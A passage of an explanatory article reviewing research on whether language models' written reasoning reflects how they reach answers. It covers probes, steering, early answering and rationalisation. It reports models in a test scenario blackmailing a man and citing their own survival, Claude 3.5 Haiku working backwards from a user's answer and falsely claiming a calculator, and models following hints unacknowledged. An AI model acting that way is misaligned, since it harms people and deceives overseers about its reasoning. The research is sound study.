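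Ambiguous questions could produce the same pattern without any fault in the reasoning. Early versions of the test gave rates between 3.2 and 19.6 per cent, which fell as the researchers removed unclear questions. They estimate that about 2 per cent of the remaining pairs are ambiguous, which is higher than the best models' rates in the table, although an ambiguous pair counts only if the model also fails it in the required way. When the researchers collected 100 responses per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, about three quarters of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

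Arcuschin and colleagues also consider the more innocent possibility that the order of the names affects which facts a model recalls, and that the model then reasons honestly from those facts. For the typical model, the facts changed but the argument did not in 52 per cent of the flagged pairs, as when the model gave two different release dates for the same film. Differences in recall could therefore explain a large share of the results, but not the 18 per cent in which the model kept the same facts and switched arguments, as Gemini did with the salt flat.

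A flagged pair shows that the model did not apply one rule consistently to both questions, but not which answer to distrust. Gemini's argument about hemispheres is sound, but the model may have answered no to that question because of the same bias that misled it on the other. A model can also pass the test when its written reasoning has no effect on its answers. If it knows both latitudes before it writes anything, it will get both questions right whatever it writes. The method is harder to apply to matters of judgment, such as loan decisions, where there may be good arguments on both sides.

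### Damaging the reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short to see when the answer stopped changing. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and let the model continue from there.

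In one algebra problem, 30 per cent of a fictional people own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed 24 per cent to 20 per cent in the model's reasoning but left the question unchanged. The model continued from the altered figure instead of using the one in the question. It reached 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67 per cent.

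Mistakes in the reasoning changed the model's answer much less often on other questions. Lanham and colleagues scored each set of questions by how often a mistake changed the answer, roughly averaged over the places where the mistake could occur. The score was 0.52 for algebra, 0.31 for a test of logic and only 0.07 for easy school science. They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone does not explain why reasoning helped. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, which suggests that its exact wording did not contain hidden information that the model used.

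On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. Lanham and colleagues took this to mean that larger models tend to reason less faithfully. But the measure depends partly on how many questions a model can already answer without reasoning. On easy science questions, the large model scored 96 per cent both with and without reasoning. It was wrong on only about 4 per cent of questions each way, so the two sets of answers had to agree at least 92 per cent of the time, however much the model relied on its reasoning. On algebra it scored 28 per cent without reasoning and 43 per cent with it, which left far more room for answers to change. When a model can already answer a question, the reasoning it writes may well have no effect on its answer, but a low rate of changed answers can also mean just that the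 questions were easy.

Parcalabescu and Frank argued more broadly in 2024, as Arcuschin and colleagues summarise, that many tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. Lanham and colleagues had acknowledged that they had no independent way to determine how their model really reasoned. Factors other than model size also matter. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models revise their first answers far more often than ordinary chat models or models trained by reinforcement learning.

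Inserting text into a model's reasoning can give misleading results. If the model notices an inserted mistake and corrects it, the answer stays the same even though the model was using its reasoning. A model may also ignore a sentence that it would never have written. *Thought Branches* tested this in an invented scenario in which a model can blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns to see whether they would prevent the blackmail. Sentences that the researchers had written themselves or taken from other reasoning had little effect. When they had the model rewrite the sentence repeatedly until it produced one with the desired meaning, the effects were much larger, and some sentences stopped the blackmail entirely. Tests that insert text the model didn't write may therefore underestimate how much its own reasoning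 matters, at least in decisions of this kind.

The same scenario provides the best candidates for stated reasons that did not affect the model's choice. Four models sometimes justified the blackmail with sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers removed these sentences and let the models continue, repeating the removal if the idea came back. It usually disappeared for good after one to four removals, and its absence hardly affected how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which a model planned the threat had a larger effect. *Thought Branches* suggests that the talk of survival is mostly rationalisation after the fact.

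That may be true, but the experiment removed only the sentences about survival. The scenario still contained whatever had prompted them, and that could have influenced the decision without the model writing about it. To find out whether survival mattered, researchers would have to remove the threat to the model from the scenario.

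## Testing when a model's answer was fixed

Damaging a model's written reasoning can show whether its answer depends on that reasoning, but not when the answer was fixed. To find out when, researchers stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer at once, or they try to read the answer from its activations before it writes anything. Both methods often find an answer early, but it is harder to establish what an early answer means for the reasoning that follows.

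### Stopping the model early

Suppose the loan assistant writes ten sentences of reasoning and then refuses the loan. A researcher deletes all ten, adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the decision is", and lets the assistant finish the sentence. The researcher then repeats the test with the first sentence restored, then the first two, and so on. If the assistant refuses every time, its reasoning never changed the decision. If it approves the loan until the sixth sentence is restored and refuses from then on, something in that sentence probably contributed to the refusal.

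Lanham and colleagues used this method, called forced or early answering, in 2023. They argued that any reasoning after the answer stops changing is post-hoc. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) writes the results as a sequence A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning and Aᵢ is the answer after step *i*. The sequence B, B, B, B suggests that the model had its answer from the start, while C, D, B, B suggests that it reached B through its reasoning.

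A model's confidence can change while its answer stays the same. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model that predicts real events. On 67 per cent of questions, the model's immediate answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on familiar kinds of question, and by less on others. It mainly concentrated probability on the candidate answer that was already ahead. A forced answer is also only what the model would say if interrupted, and it may be little more than a guess.

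### Reading the answer before the reasoning

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Cox and colleagues built probes to predict a model's final answer before it began to reason. They used five small chat models and four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a social action was acceptable, whether a statement about sport was plausible, and whether a statement fitted a description of how several objects were ordered.

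Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at the colon, the last token before the reasoning, for 500 questions of each kind. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted:

*w* = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, *w*, is a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow from the typical "no" state to the typical "yes" state. For each of 500 new questions, they measured how closely the activations *x* lined up with this arrow:

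score = cos(*x*, *w*) = (*x* · *w*) / (|*x*| |*w*|)

The score is 1 if *x* and *w* point in exactly the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the probe works, questions the model will answer "yes" score higher than those it will answer "no".

Researchers measure a probe's success by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model answered yes than to one that it answered no. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 0.99 means that the probe ranks 99 pairs in 100 correctly. The probe is predicting the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is right.

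| Model | Anachronisms | Social judgments | Sport | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

The probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly on anachronisms and social judgments, but did much worse on logical deduction. Reasoning also raised accuracy most on logical deduction, on average, though only slightly more than on sport. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models worked out their logical deduction answers while they wrote. The figures come from the best layer in each case, so they slightly overstate how well the probes did.

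A low probe score does not prove that the model had not yet settled on an answer, however. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B gave the same answer in all 50 cases when the researchers deleted its reasoning, yet the probe for that model and task scored only 0.69. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the deletion test covered only questions that the model had answered correctly. The model also does more computation on each token of the phrase that asks for its answer, and may work out the answer then. Still, a model can apparently be ready to give an answer that a simple probe cannot detect.

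### Pushing the model towards the opposite answer

A probe may also read something that predicts the answer but has no influence on it. To check, Cox and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations to see whether its output changes. As the model wrote each token, they replaced *x* at one layer with

*x*′ = *x* + α*w*

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative α towards no. The researchers took questions that the models had answered correctly and pushed them towards the wrong answer. Because any strong disturbance might confuse a model, they also tried random vectors of the same length as *w* and at right angles to it.

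For all five models and all four tasks, *w* changed more answers than the random directions did. The random directions also changed answers, but their effect generally levelled off at about half of them, as one would expect of a model reduced to guessing between two options. They affected the two largest models least, so the advantage of *w* was clearest there.

Some of the steered models invented a premise to support the wrong answer, as in the example about Messi. Before steering, Qwen 2.5 1.5B had said that "telling on people" was inappropriate, but after steering it equated this with whistleblowing and approved of it. Others stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

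Many responses had both faults, with false premises and a conclusion that did not follow even from those. GPT-5-mini classified the responses, and the researchers had it relabel a random sample of 200 to check its consistency. It had originally put 47 in the first group, 40 in the second, and 108 in the group with both faults. Over half of the sample was therefore muddled reasoning rather than a neat defence of a fixed answer. GPT-5-mini gave the same label again 81.5 per cent of the time.

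Cox and colleagues treat conclusions that do not follow from the written reasoning as evidence that the answer bypassed it. But they steered every token after the prompt, including the answer, so steering may have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest that a future experiment stop steering before the answer. Where the model invented premises, steering may instead have altered the facts it recalled, and the answer may then have followed from those facts, in which case the reasoning would have contributed. The direction *w* also seems to represent a general concept more than an answer to a particular question. For anachronisms, the results included "impossible" when the researchers translated it into words.

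Steering had little effect on GPT-OSS 20B, the only model Cox and colleagues tested that was trained to reason at length. The probes also did worse on it, except on anachronisms, where the AUC was above 0.9. Even there, pushing along *w* changed only slightly more answers than pushing in a random direction. They suggest that such models depend more on what they write, but acknowledge that the method may not suit these models.

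### Choosing a tool before reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. Just before the reasoning began, probes predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions. The predictions got worse about 5 per cent of the way through the reasoning, then became nearly perfect by the end. The early and late predictions agreed over 80 per cent of the time.

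At the strongest settings, steering changed the model's choice in 11 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the questions and which way it was pushed. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task never changed the choice. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when its only tool was for setting the volume. The model normally replied that it could not play the song. After steering, it wrote that the tool did not match the request, but that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

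Two other models judged how Qwen3-4B had justified its steered tool calls on one set of questions. They agreed on 58 of the calls, and in 53 of those they found that it had invented facts, settings or user intentions. When the researchers steered it away from calling tools, it was more likely to deliberate at length. For example, when asked to find a hair salon in Pleasanton, it considered whether the city name needed a state after it, then asked for more information.

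These look like rationalisations, but the reasoning seems to have affected the choice. The strongest steering towards a tool call changed 62 per cent of Qwen3-4B's choices on that set of questions with reasoning switched on, but only 29 per cent with it switched off. If the reasoning had played no part, switching it off should have made little difference. Steering acted on every token, so a longer text gave it more chances to take effect, but the effect still appears to have built up while the model was reasoning.

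*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) used a probe on Qwen3-4B to predict something narrower, whether the model was about to call a tool needlessly. The probe scored 0.083 before the reasoning and 0.676 at the end, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Another signal was already easy to read before the reasoning. Even for a single model choosing tools, when it decided depends on which decision the researchers look for.

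### Easy recall and hard problems

The difficulty of the question matters too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recalling facts, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps to solve.

At each point in the reasoning, they compared predictions of the final answer from a probe, from forced answering, and from a monitor, a separate model that read the text so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer. The probes combined activations from many tokens because single-token probes did little better than chance.

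On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up only later. On the science questions, all three began much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the monitor's did. A figure near zero means they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on recall and 0.012 on science. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on recall and 0.227 on science.

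They call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing as if it were still undecided. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe had given the final answer over 90 per cent confidence since the end of the prompt. On a question about Python, the probe again reached 90 per cent, for an answer that suited Python 2. At step 38 the model took into account that the question was about Python 3 and changed its answer. A high reading can therefore come before a real correction as well as before apparently empty repetition.

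Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations in the text were a sign of uncertainty, but an unreliable one. They appeared in 2.0 per cent of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout, and 4.5 per cent in other responses. They sometimes came before a shift in the probe's reading and sometimes after, with no consistent pattern across models and questions.

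A practical test suggests that much of the text on easy questions was unnecessary. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent saved 68 per cent of the tokens on the recall questions and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy. That average could still include an occasional Python question where stopping early would have left the mistake uncorrected.

### The commitment boundary

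Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the exact sentence at which an answer becomes stable. They forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning from three models, on problems in mathematics, logic and science. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's confidence in its preferred answer after sentence *i*. The change that the sentence brings is

Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

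and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. If the confidence is 0.20 before any reasoning and then 0.22, 0.25, 0.91, 0.93 and 0.92, the boundary is the third sentence, which raises it by 0.66.

A series that rises at all has a largest rise, so this definition would give a boundary even in reasoning where confidence built up slowly. The evidence for a real boundary is that the rise was sharp and lasting. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and in all three models confidence stayed high afterwards.

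Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary 13 to 23 per cent of the way through its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B 43 to 68 per cent of the way through. Scalena and colleagues, unlike Boppana and colleagues, conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty. This disagreement may come from the choice of questions. Scalena and colleagues dropped every case in which the model answered correctly without reasoning, which would have removed many of the questions that required only easy recall.

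Reasoning before the boundary clearly affected some answers, since models sometimes became confident of one answer and then switched to another. When GPT-OSS 20B did this on mathematics problems, its reasoning averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 otherwise.

The researchers tested the text on either side of the boundary by changing some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they altered 20 per cent of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same 95 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when they altered the same share of numbers up to the boundary. When they altered half the numbers, the answer stayed the same 72 per cent of the time for changes after the boundary and 27 per cent for changes up to it.

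Scalena and colleagues call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. The term is too strong for the last result, in which damaging the text after the boundary changed 28 per cent of the answers. The comparison was also uneven, because a model with damaged later text could still read its intact earlier reasoning, while a model with damaged earlier text had no other reasoning to rely on. The researchers caution that later steps may have uses that forced answers do not reveal, such as preparing the model for a follow-up question.

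Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used a different readout to study nine models. For each step, they checked whether the activations favoured the correct answer and whether the text had stated it. The two agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0 per cent were steps written after the internal signal had settled, and replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged. But reasoning tended to improve accuracy most on the tasks where the activations and text agreed least. A chain of thought can therefore help a model reach an answer without reliably showing when the model reached it.

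### From a readable answer to idle reasoning

These findings invite a short argument:

1. Before a model reasons, a probe can predict its final answer.
2. Therefore its activations already contain that answer.
3. Therefore the model has already decided.
4. Therefore the reasoning it goes on to write is idle.

The opening claim is true of many easy questions and some choices of tool. None of the conclusions drawn from it is safe.

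A probe may predict a model's answer from features of the question alone, even if the activations don't yet encode an answer. For example, some of the tool-choice questions came with no tools, and a probe could do well on those by detecting that. One way to check for this is to compare the probe with a classifier given only the text. *Why2Speak* (2026) did this for a model that decides whether to intervene. Before the reasoning, the probe reached an AUC of 0.664 and the text classifier 0.631, a gap smaller than the margin of error. The decision appeared to form during the reasoning. Successful steering is better evidence than prediction alone, because a direction that only encoded features of the question would be less likely to change the answer.

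A probe used during the reasoning may pick up the word that the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and tested probes on its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate that the model was about to name 96.6 per cent of the time. Another, trained to read the final answer from the same activations, was right 22.1 per cent of the time, where chance was 18.6 per cent. Accuracy in reading the final answer rose from 18.2 per cent sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion to 85.7 per cent one token before.

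Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. When they used Qwen3-8B, general-knowledge questions and a different type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. Their objection is also weaker against the probes of Cox and colleagues, which read the activations at a colon, before the model was about to name anything. Those probes also avoid a problem with tools that answer plain-language questions about activations. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), such a tool's reports about an early answer depended on how the researchers worded the question.

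An answer present in the activations may still be tentative. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, early answers often changed when the researchers supplied reasoning for the opposite view. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares what probes can read with the answer the model would give at each point. Probes could read the carry digits at several stages of a calculation, but the model's own answer kept changing and usually became reliably correct only near the end.

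*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) therefore uses the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers instead of a trained probe, and dates commitment from when the model's preference becomes stable. This is closer to what people mean by a decision, because it requires the preference to last. But a preference can last simply because no good argument against it came up. As with Judy and the moustache, how a view began is a separate question from what would now change it.

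An early decision also doesn't make the later reasoning useless, since the model may use that reasoning to check its answer. A check that finds no error leaves the answer unchanged, so these experiments can't distinguish it from reasoning that has no effect. The difference appears when the early answer is wrong. If the model then tends to correct itself, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the Python case, its reasoning helps explain why it keeps the answers it doesn't change.

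For some decisions, later reasoning seems to be a weak check on the early answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined whether models refuse or comply with requests that may be harmful. It accepts that deciding early is not a fault when the request is clear. But later reasoning rarely changed the models' initial decisions, and no model became consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. This is much better evidence that the reasoning was idle than a successful probe would be, because the study looked at what the reasoning changed.

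### When a model is right to ignore its reasoning

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, questions whether a model's answer should follow from its written reasoning. Imagine that a psychologist asks you which language most people speak in Paris, then uses a machine to control your voice. You hear yourself say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. You then hear yourself begin to state the language most people speak in Paris, but the machine switches off before the last word, and you have to supply it.

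"Italian" would be consistent with what you have just said, but "French" is true. An experimenter who had planted the mistake to test your faithfulness would mark "French" as unfaithful. Models face the same choice when researchers put errors in their reasoning. Cox and colleagues similarly say that when a model makes a slip of its own, it may do better to return to a correct answer it was confident of before it began than to follow the slip to a wrong conclusion.

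Ignoring faulty reasoning can therefore be the better behaviour, so a low score on such a test is not in itself a defect. But ignoring the mistake still leaves the reader with an explanation that does not support the answer. The best response would be to say "French" and point out the mistake.

nostalgebraist also points out that the reasoning and the answer may have a common source. On an easy question, the model may work out both the answer and the grounds for it before it writes anything, and then report each in turn. Deleting the report would not change the answer, yet the report would be accurate, like that of a loan assistant that refuses because of the debts and only then mentions them. Early answering and probes can show that such text came late and had no effect. To show that the justification was retrofitted, researchers would need evidence that the debts themselves played no part.

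### When the test changes the model

Altering a model's reasoning may also change how the model uses it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS 20B add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step. To add 435 to 111, it would write 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed a digit, for example turning 511 + 30 into 611 + 30, and checked whether the model wrote 641.

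Across all the steps, the model followed the altered number only 39.3 per cent of the time. Even when it just had to copy the finished sum into its answer, it ignored the change in about half the cases. The model may never have relied on the written steps, or it may have relied on them until the researchers introduced an error.

To tell these apart, Kang and colleagues controlled the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much it draws on each earlier token. They recorded attention patterns from unaltered sums, then made the model use those patterns on altered sums. The model then followed the altered number on the second addition 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when its attention was free to adjust. Imposing patterns from other altered sums gave only 14.7 per cent, so fixing the attention in place did not by itself cause the rise. The model had apparently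 been shifting its attention away from numbers that looked wrong.

A test that plants an error can thus make a model stop using a step it would normally use, so its reasoning seems to affect the answer less than it normally does. Kang and colleagues studied only addition, and the effect was weaker at most other steps, but the same problem could affect the tests in which Scalena and colleagues altered numbers. Probes avoid this problem because they don't interfere with the model, but for the same reason they cannot show what caused the answer.

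Kang and colleagues also let the model continue after an alteration, and sorted 60 of the results by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3 per cent of them and carried it through to a wrong total in 3.3 per cent. In 13.3 per cent, it gave the right total without acknowledging that its steps led to a different one. In the remaining 10 per cent, it added a step that cancelled the error. For instance, after the researchers changed 252 + 100 to 252 + 500, it subtracted 325 and reached the correct total of 427. To choose 325, the model must in effect have already had the total, so this is a clear case of working backwards from an answer. But it happened only after the researchers altered the sum, so it does not show that the model works backwards when its reasoning is left unaltered.

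## How models build reasons backwards from an answer

A model can also work backwards when nobody has tampered with its reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues traced what Claude 3.5 Haiku did when a user gave it a math problem along with an answer.

### A cosine worked out from the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly, but it gave the value as 0.8, which leads to 4. The tracing suggested that it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by.

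As written: cos(23423) = 0.8, and 0.8 × 5 = 4

As traced: 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

To find this out, the researchers built a more readable substitute for part of the model. It contains 30 million features, artificial neurons that often stand for a recognisable concept, such as a particular number. For any prompt, the researchers can graph how these features affect one another and the next token. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked it by suppressing features in the real model. Suppressing those for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new answer.

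With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so someone who checked that step to one decimal place would get 0.8 and find nothing wrong. The evidence that the model worked backwards is that its figure depended on the user's answer.

Two other problems gave different results. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it actually worked out the square root of 64, and it reached the correct result whatever answer the user suggested, despite some second-guessing. When it had to find the same cosine without a suggested answer, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, so the model was apparently guessing, but Lindsey and colleagues could not rule out that their method had missed one. For example, the model might have favoured values near 1 or −1, which are the most common for cosines of random numbers.

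The written 0.8 may still have affected the final answer. If the model multiplied it by 5 to get 4, changing it to 0.6 might have changed the answer to 3, and a test that damages the reasoning would have shown that the reasoning mattered. But the 0.8 only carried the user's answer from the prompt to the end of the reply. The justification was retrofitted because the cosine, its stated grounds, played no part.

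The tracing method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers have tried, and they chose to publish successes. They already had a clear idea of what they might find when they looked. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so the graph cannot explain why the model used the user's answer. Their example shows that a model can reason backwards in this way, but not how often it does.

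### Motivated, aligned and resistant answers

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for backward reasoning on a larger scale. They gave three small open models thousands of multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and sorted the answers into the three categories below, which use a hint pointing to B as the example.

| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
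|---|---|---|
| Motivated | C | B |
| Resistant | C | C |
| Aligned | B | B |

Motivated responses were most common when the hint presented B as the model's own earlier answer and least common when the hint was in a formatting tag. Models resisted the hints most often on algebra and were much easier to sway on commonsense questions. Answers seldom changed to an option the hint had not named, as accidental changes often would, so accident probably explains few of the changes.

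A motivated answer and an aligned one end in the same letter and may come with the same argument. The hint may have produced even an aligned answer, although the model would have chosen the same letter without it. Similarly, when an applicant's debts and address are each enough for a refusal, the address may be the actual reason.

Mirtaheri and Belkin set aside responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint, then trained probes to tell motivated answers from aligned ones. For comparison, they gave the prompt, reasoning and answer to a monitor, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano. A probe that read the model's activations before it had written anything did about as well as the monitor. A probe that read them at the end of the reasoning did better, clearly for two of the models and by a smaller margin for Llama 3.1 8B. Probes used before the reasoning began to distinguish motivated answers from both other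 categories had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.82.

A model's activations therefore contain information about whether a hint will change its answer, and a monitor that reads only the text misses some of it, though a stronger monitor might miss less. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that they do not know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features help cause the behaviour. If a model usually answers correctly by itself, most aligned answers follow correct hints and most motivated ones follow wrong hints. A probe could then do well just by detecting whether the model represents the hinted option as correct.

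Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify the option named in the hint. In one example, Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions after reading a hint presented as an expert's opinion. At the start of the reasoning, a probe on one middle layer identified the hinted option 99 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell close to chance (25 per cent) partway through, then rose to 95 per cent near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

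The late rise could just reflect the letter the model was about to write, which often matched the hint. But probes at the end of the reasoning could also identify hints the model had not followed, which counts against this explanation. It also means that when a probe can identify a hint, this doesn't prove the model used it. The dip in the middle doesn't show that the hint had stopped mattering, because the model can draw on the prompt at any point, and *Thought Branches* found that a hint can nudge the reasoning a little at a time.

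### When the model already favours an answer

A model can also reason towards an answer that nobody has suggested. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models from three families, the activations at the end of each answer option encode how correct that option seems to the model. When the researchers used this signal to steer a model towards an option, it wrote reasoning in support of that option. Cox and colleagues saw something similar when a model they had steered said that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics, which fits the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku could work out the square root but not the cosine.

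*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* looks for the same influence without steering. It estimates a model's prior belief from the probabilities the model gives each option before reasoning, and counts the belief as strong if those probabilities are concentrated on few options. On commonsense questions, when Mistral 7B's belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning and devoted more of it to the option it supported and less to why the others were wrong. This is a correlation, and a question with an obvious answer may leave less to discuss.

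The researchers also gave Mistral reasoning written by another model, OLMo 2 7B, that supported an answer Mistral did not favour. Mistral adopted that answer 83.3 per cent of the time when its own belief was weak, but 51.0 per cent when it was strong. Models with strong beliefs therefore seem to give less weight to the reasoning they are given. But the researchers did not vary the strength of a model's belief about the same question, so some other difference between the questions could explain the result.

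### Writing towards a required answer

Some training methods deliberately have models work backwards. An influential early example is *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which improves a model using its own written reasoning. The model answers a large set of questions and writes a rationale for each answer. The researchers keep the rationales that ended in a correct answer and train the model on them.

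By itself, this teaches the model nothing from the questions it got wrong. For those, STaR shows the model the correct answer and asks it for a rationale. One prompt asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and marks "grocery cart" as correct. The accompanying rationale explains that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that a cart makes the most sense. The training then proceeds in three steps:

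1. The model reads the question with the correct answer marked, and writes a rationale.
2. If the rationale ends in the correct answer, the researchers save it with the question but remove the mark.
3. The model learns to produce that rationale and answer from the question alone.

The saved example resembles an arrest report that begins with the lane change, but it still helped the model learn. Trained with STaR, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, scored 72.5 per cent on commonsense questions, almost matching a model 30 times larger that had trained on answers alone. A rationale written with the answer in view can be sound, and for a sum it may be exactly the right working, but STaR checks only that it ends in the correct answer.

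The reasoning can look very different when the required answer is wrong. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (Ikram, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to generate realistic examples of pupils' mistakes. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a problem, its correct answer and a pupil's wrong answer, and asked for working in which one plausible mistake led to the wrong answer. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, gets 5 more from her husband, uses 3 to taste her stew, and has 12 when she sets the table. The model wrote *x* − 3 + 5 = 12 and correctly found that the package held 10. To reach the required answer of 4, it then wrote that because Julia had used 3 of her spoons, the package held 10 − 6 = 4, although nothing in the problem explains the 6.

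In another solution, the model correctly calculated 12 ÷ 2 × 3 = 18. It then labeled this result wrong and wrote 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36, although that expression also equals 18. Ikram and colleagues call this pattern "correct-then-fudge".

A judging model gave 23.8 per cent of 26,584 solutions the lowest score for realism. That score also covered incoherent arithmetic, so the share that began correctly and were then changed to fit an answer is unknown. The judging model also failed to flag some solutions of this kind. In one that the researchers kept, the working correctly shows that a driver must average 90 miles per hour, but the answer is given as 60.

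As a second check, the researchers hid the last line of each solution and had another model finish it. That model reached the required wrong answer only 42.9 per cent of the time, although the judge had given 67.3 per cent of the solutions the top score for realism. So a solution can look convincing even when its steps don't lead to the answer it gives.

Claude Sonnet 4 was following instructions, so these figures do not measure how often models alter a correct solution without being asked. They show how noticeable a forced step can be when no valid calculation leads to the required answer. Anyone can notice the stray 6 in the spoon problem, but few readers could check the cosine of 23,423 without a calculator.

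### Does training teach models to reason backwards?

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a known answer shapes the reasoning that a model writes. At each token, they compared the model's uncertainty about what comes next with and without the answer in view. Let *Q* be the question, *A* the answer and *R* the reasoning so far. Their measure, which they call trajectory anchoring, is the average over all tokens of

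*H*(next token | *Q*, *R*) − *H*(next token | *Q*, *A*, *R*)

where *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If knowing the answer makes no difference, the result is zero.

They then told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. On their rescaled measures, the overlap between the wording of the reasoning and the answer fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but trajectory anchoring, the reasoning's dependence on the answer, rose from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who keep thinking of a white bear after being told not to, but did not look inside the model for such a process. Anchoring fell to 33.3 when the model instead wrote an outline of the steps without any results and then filled it in.

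Training on reasoning written with the answer in view sometimes seemed to do serious harm. Qwen3-8B's score on competition mathematics fell from 70.0 to 33.3 per cent after such training. Peng and colleagues think the model had learned a confident style without exploration, which fails when the answer is unknown. But the training questions contained little comparable mathematics, which may explain part of the fall. In a smaller experiment on open-ended requests instead of mathematics, the difference was much smaller. Reasoning written without sight of the answer led to a score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for reasoning written with it.

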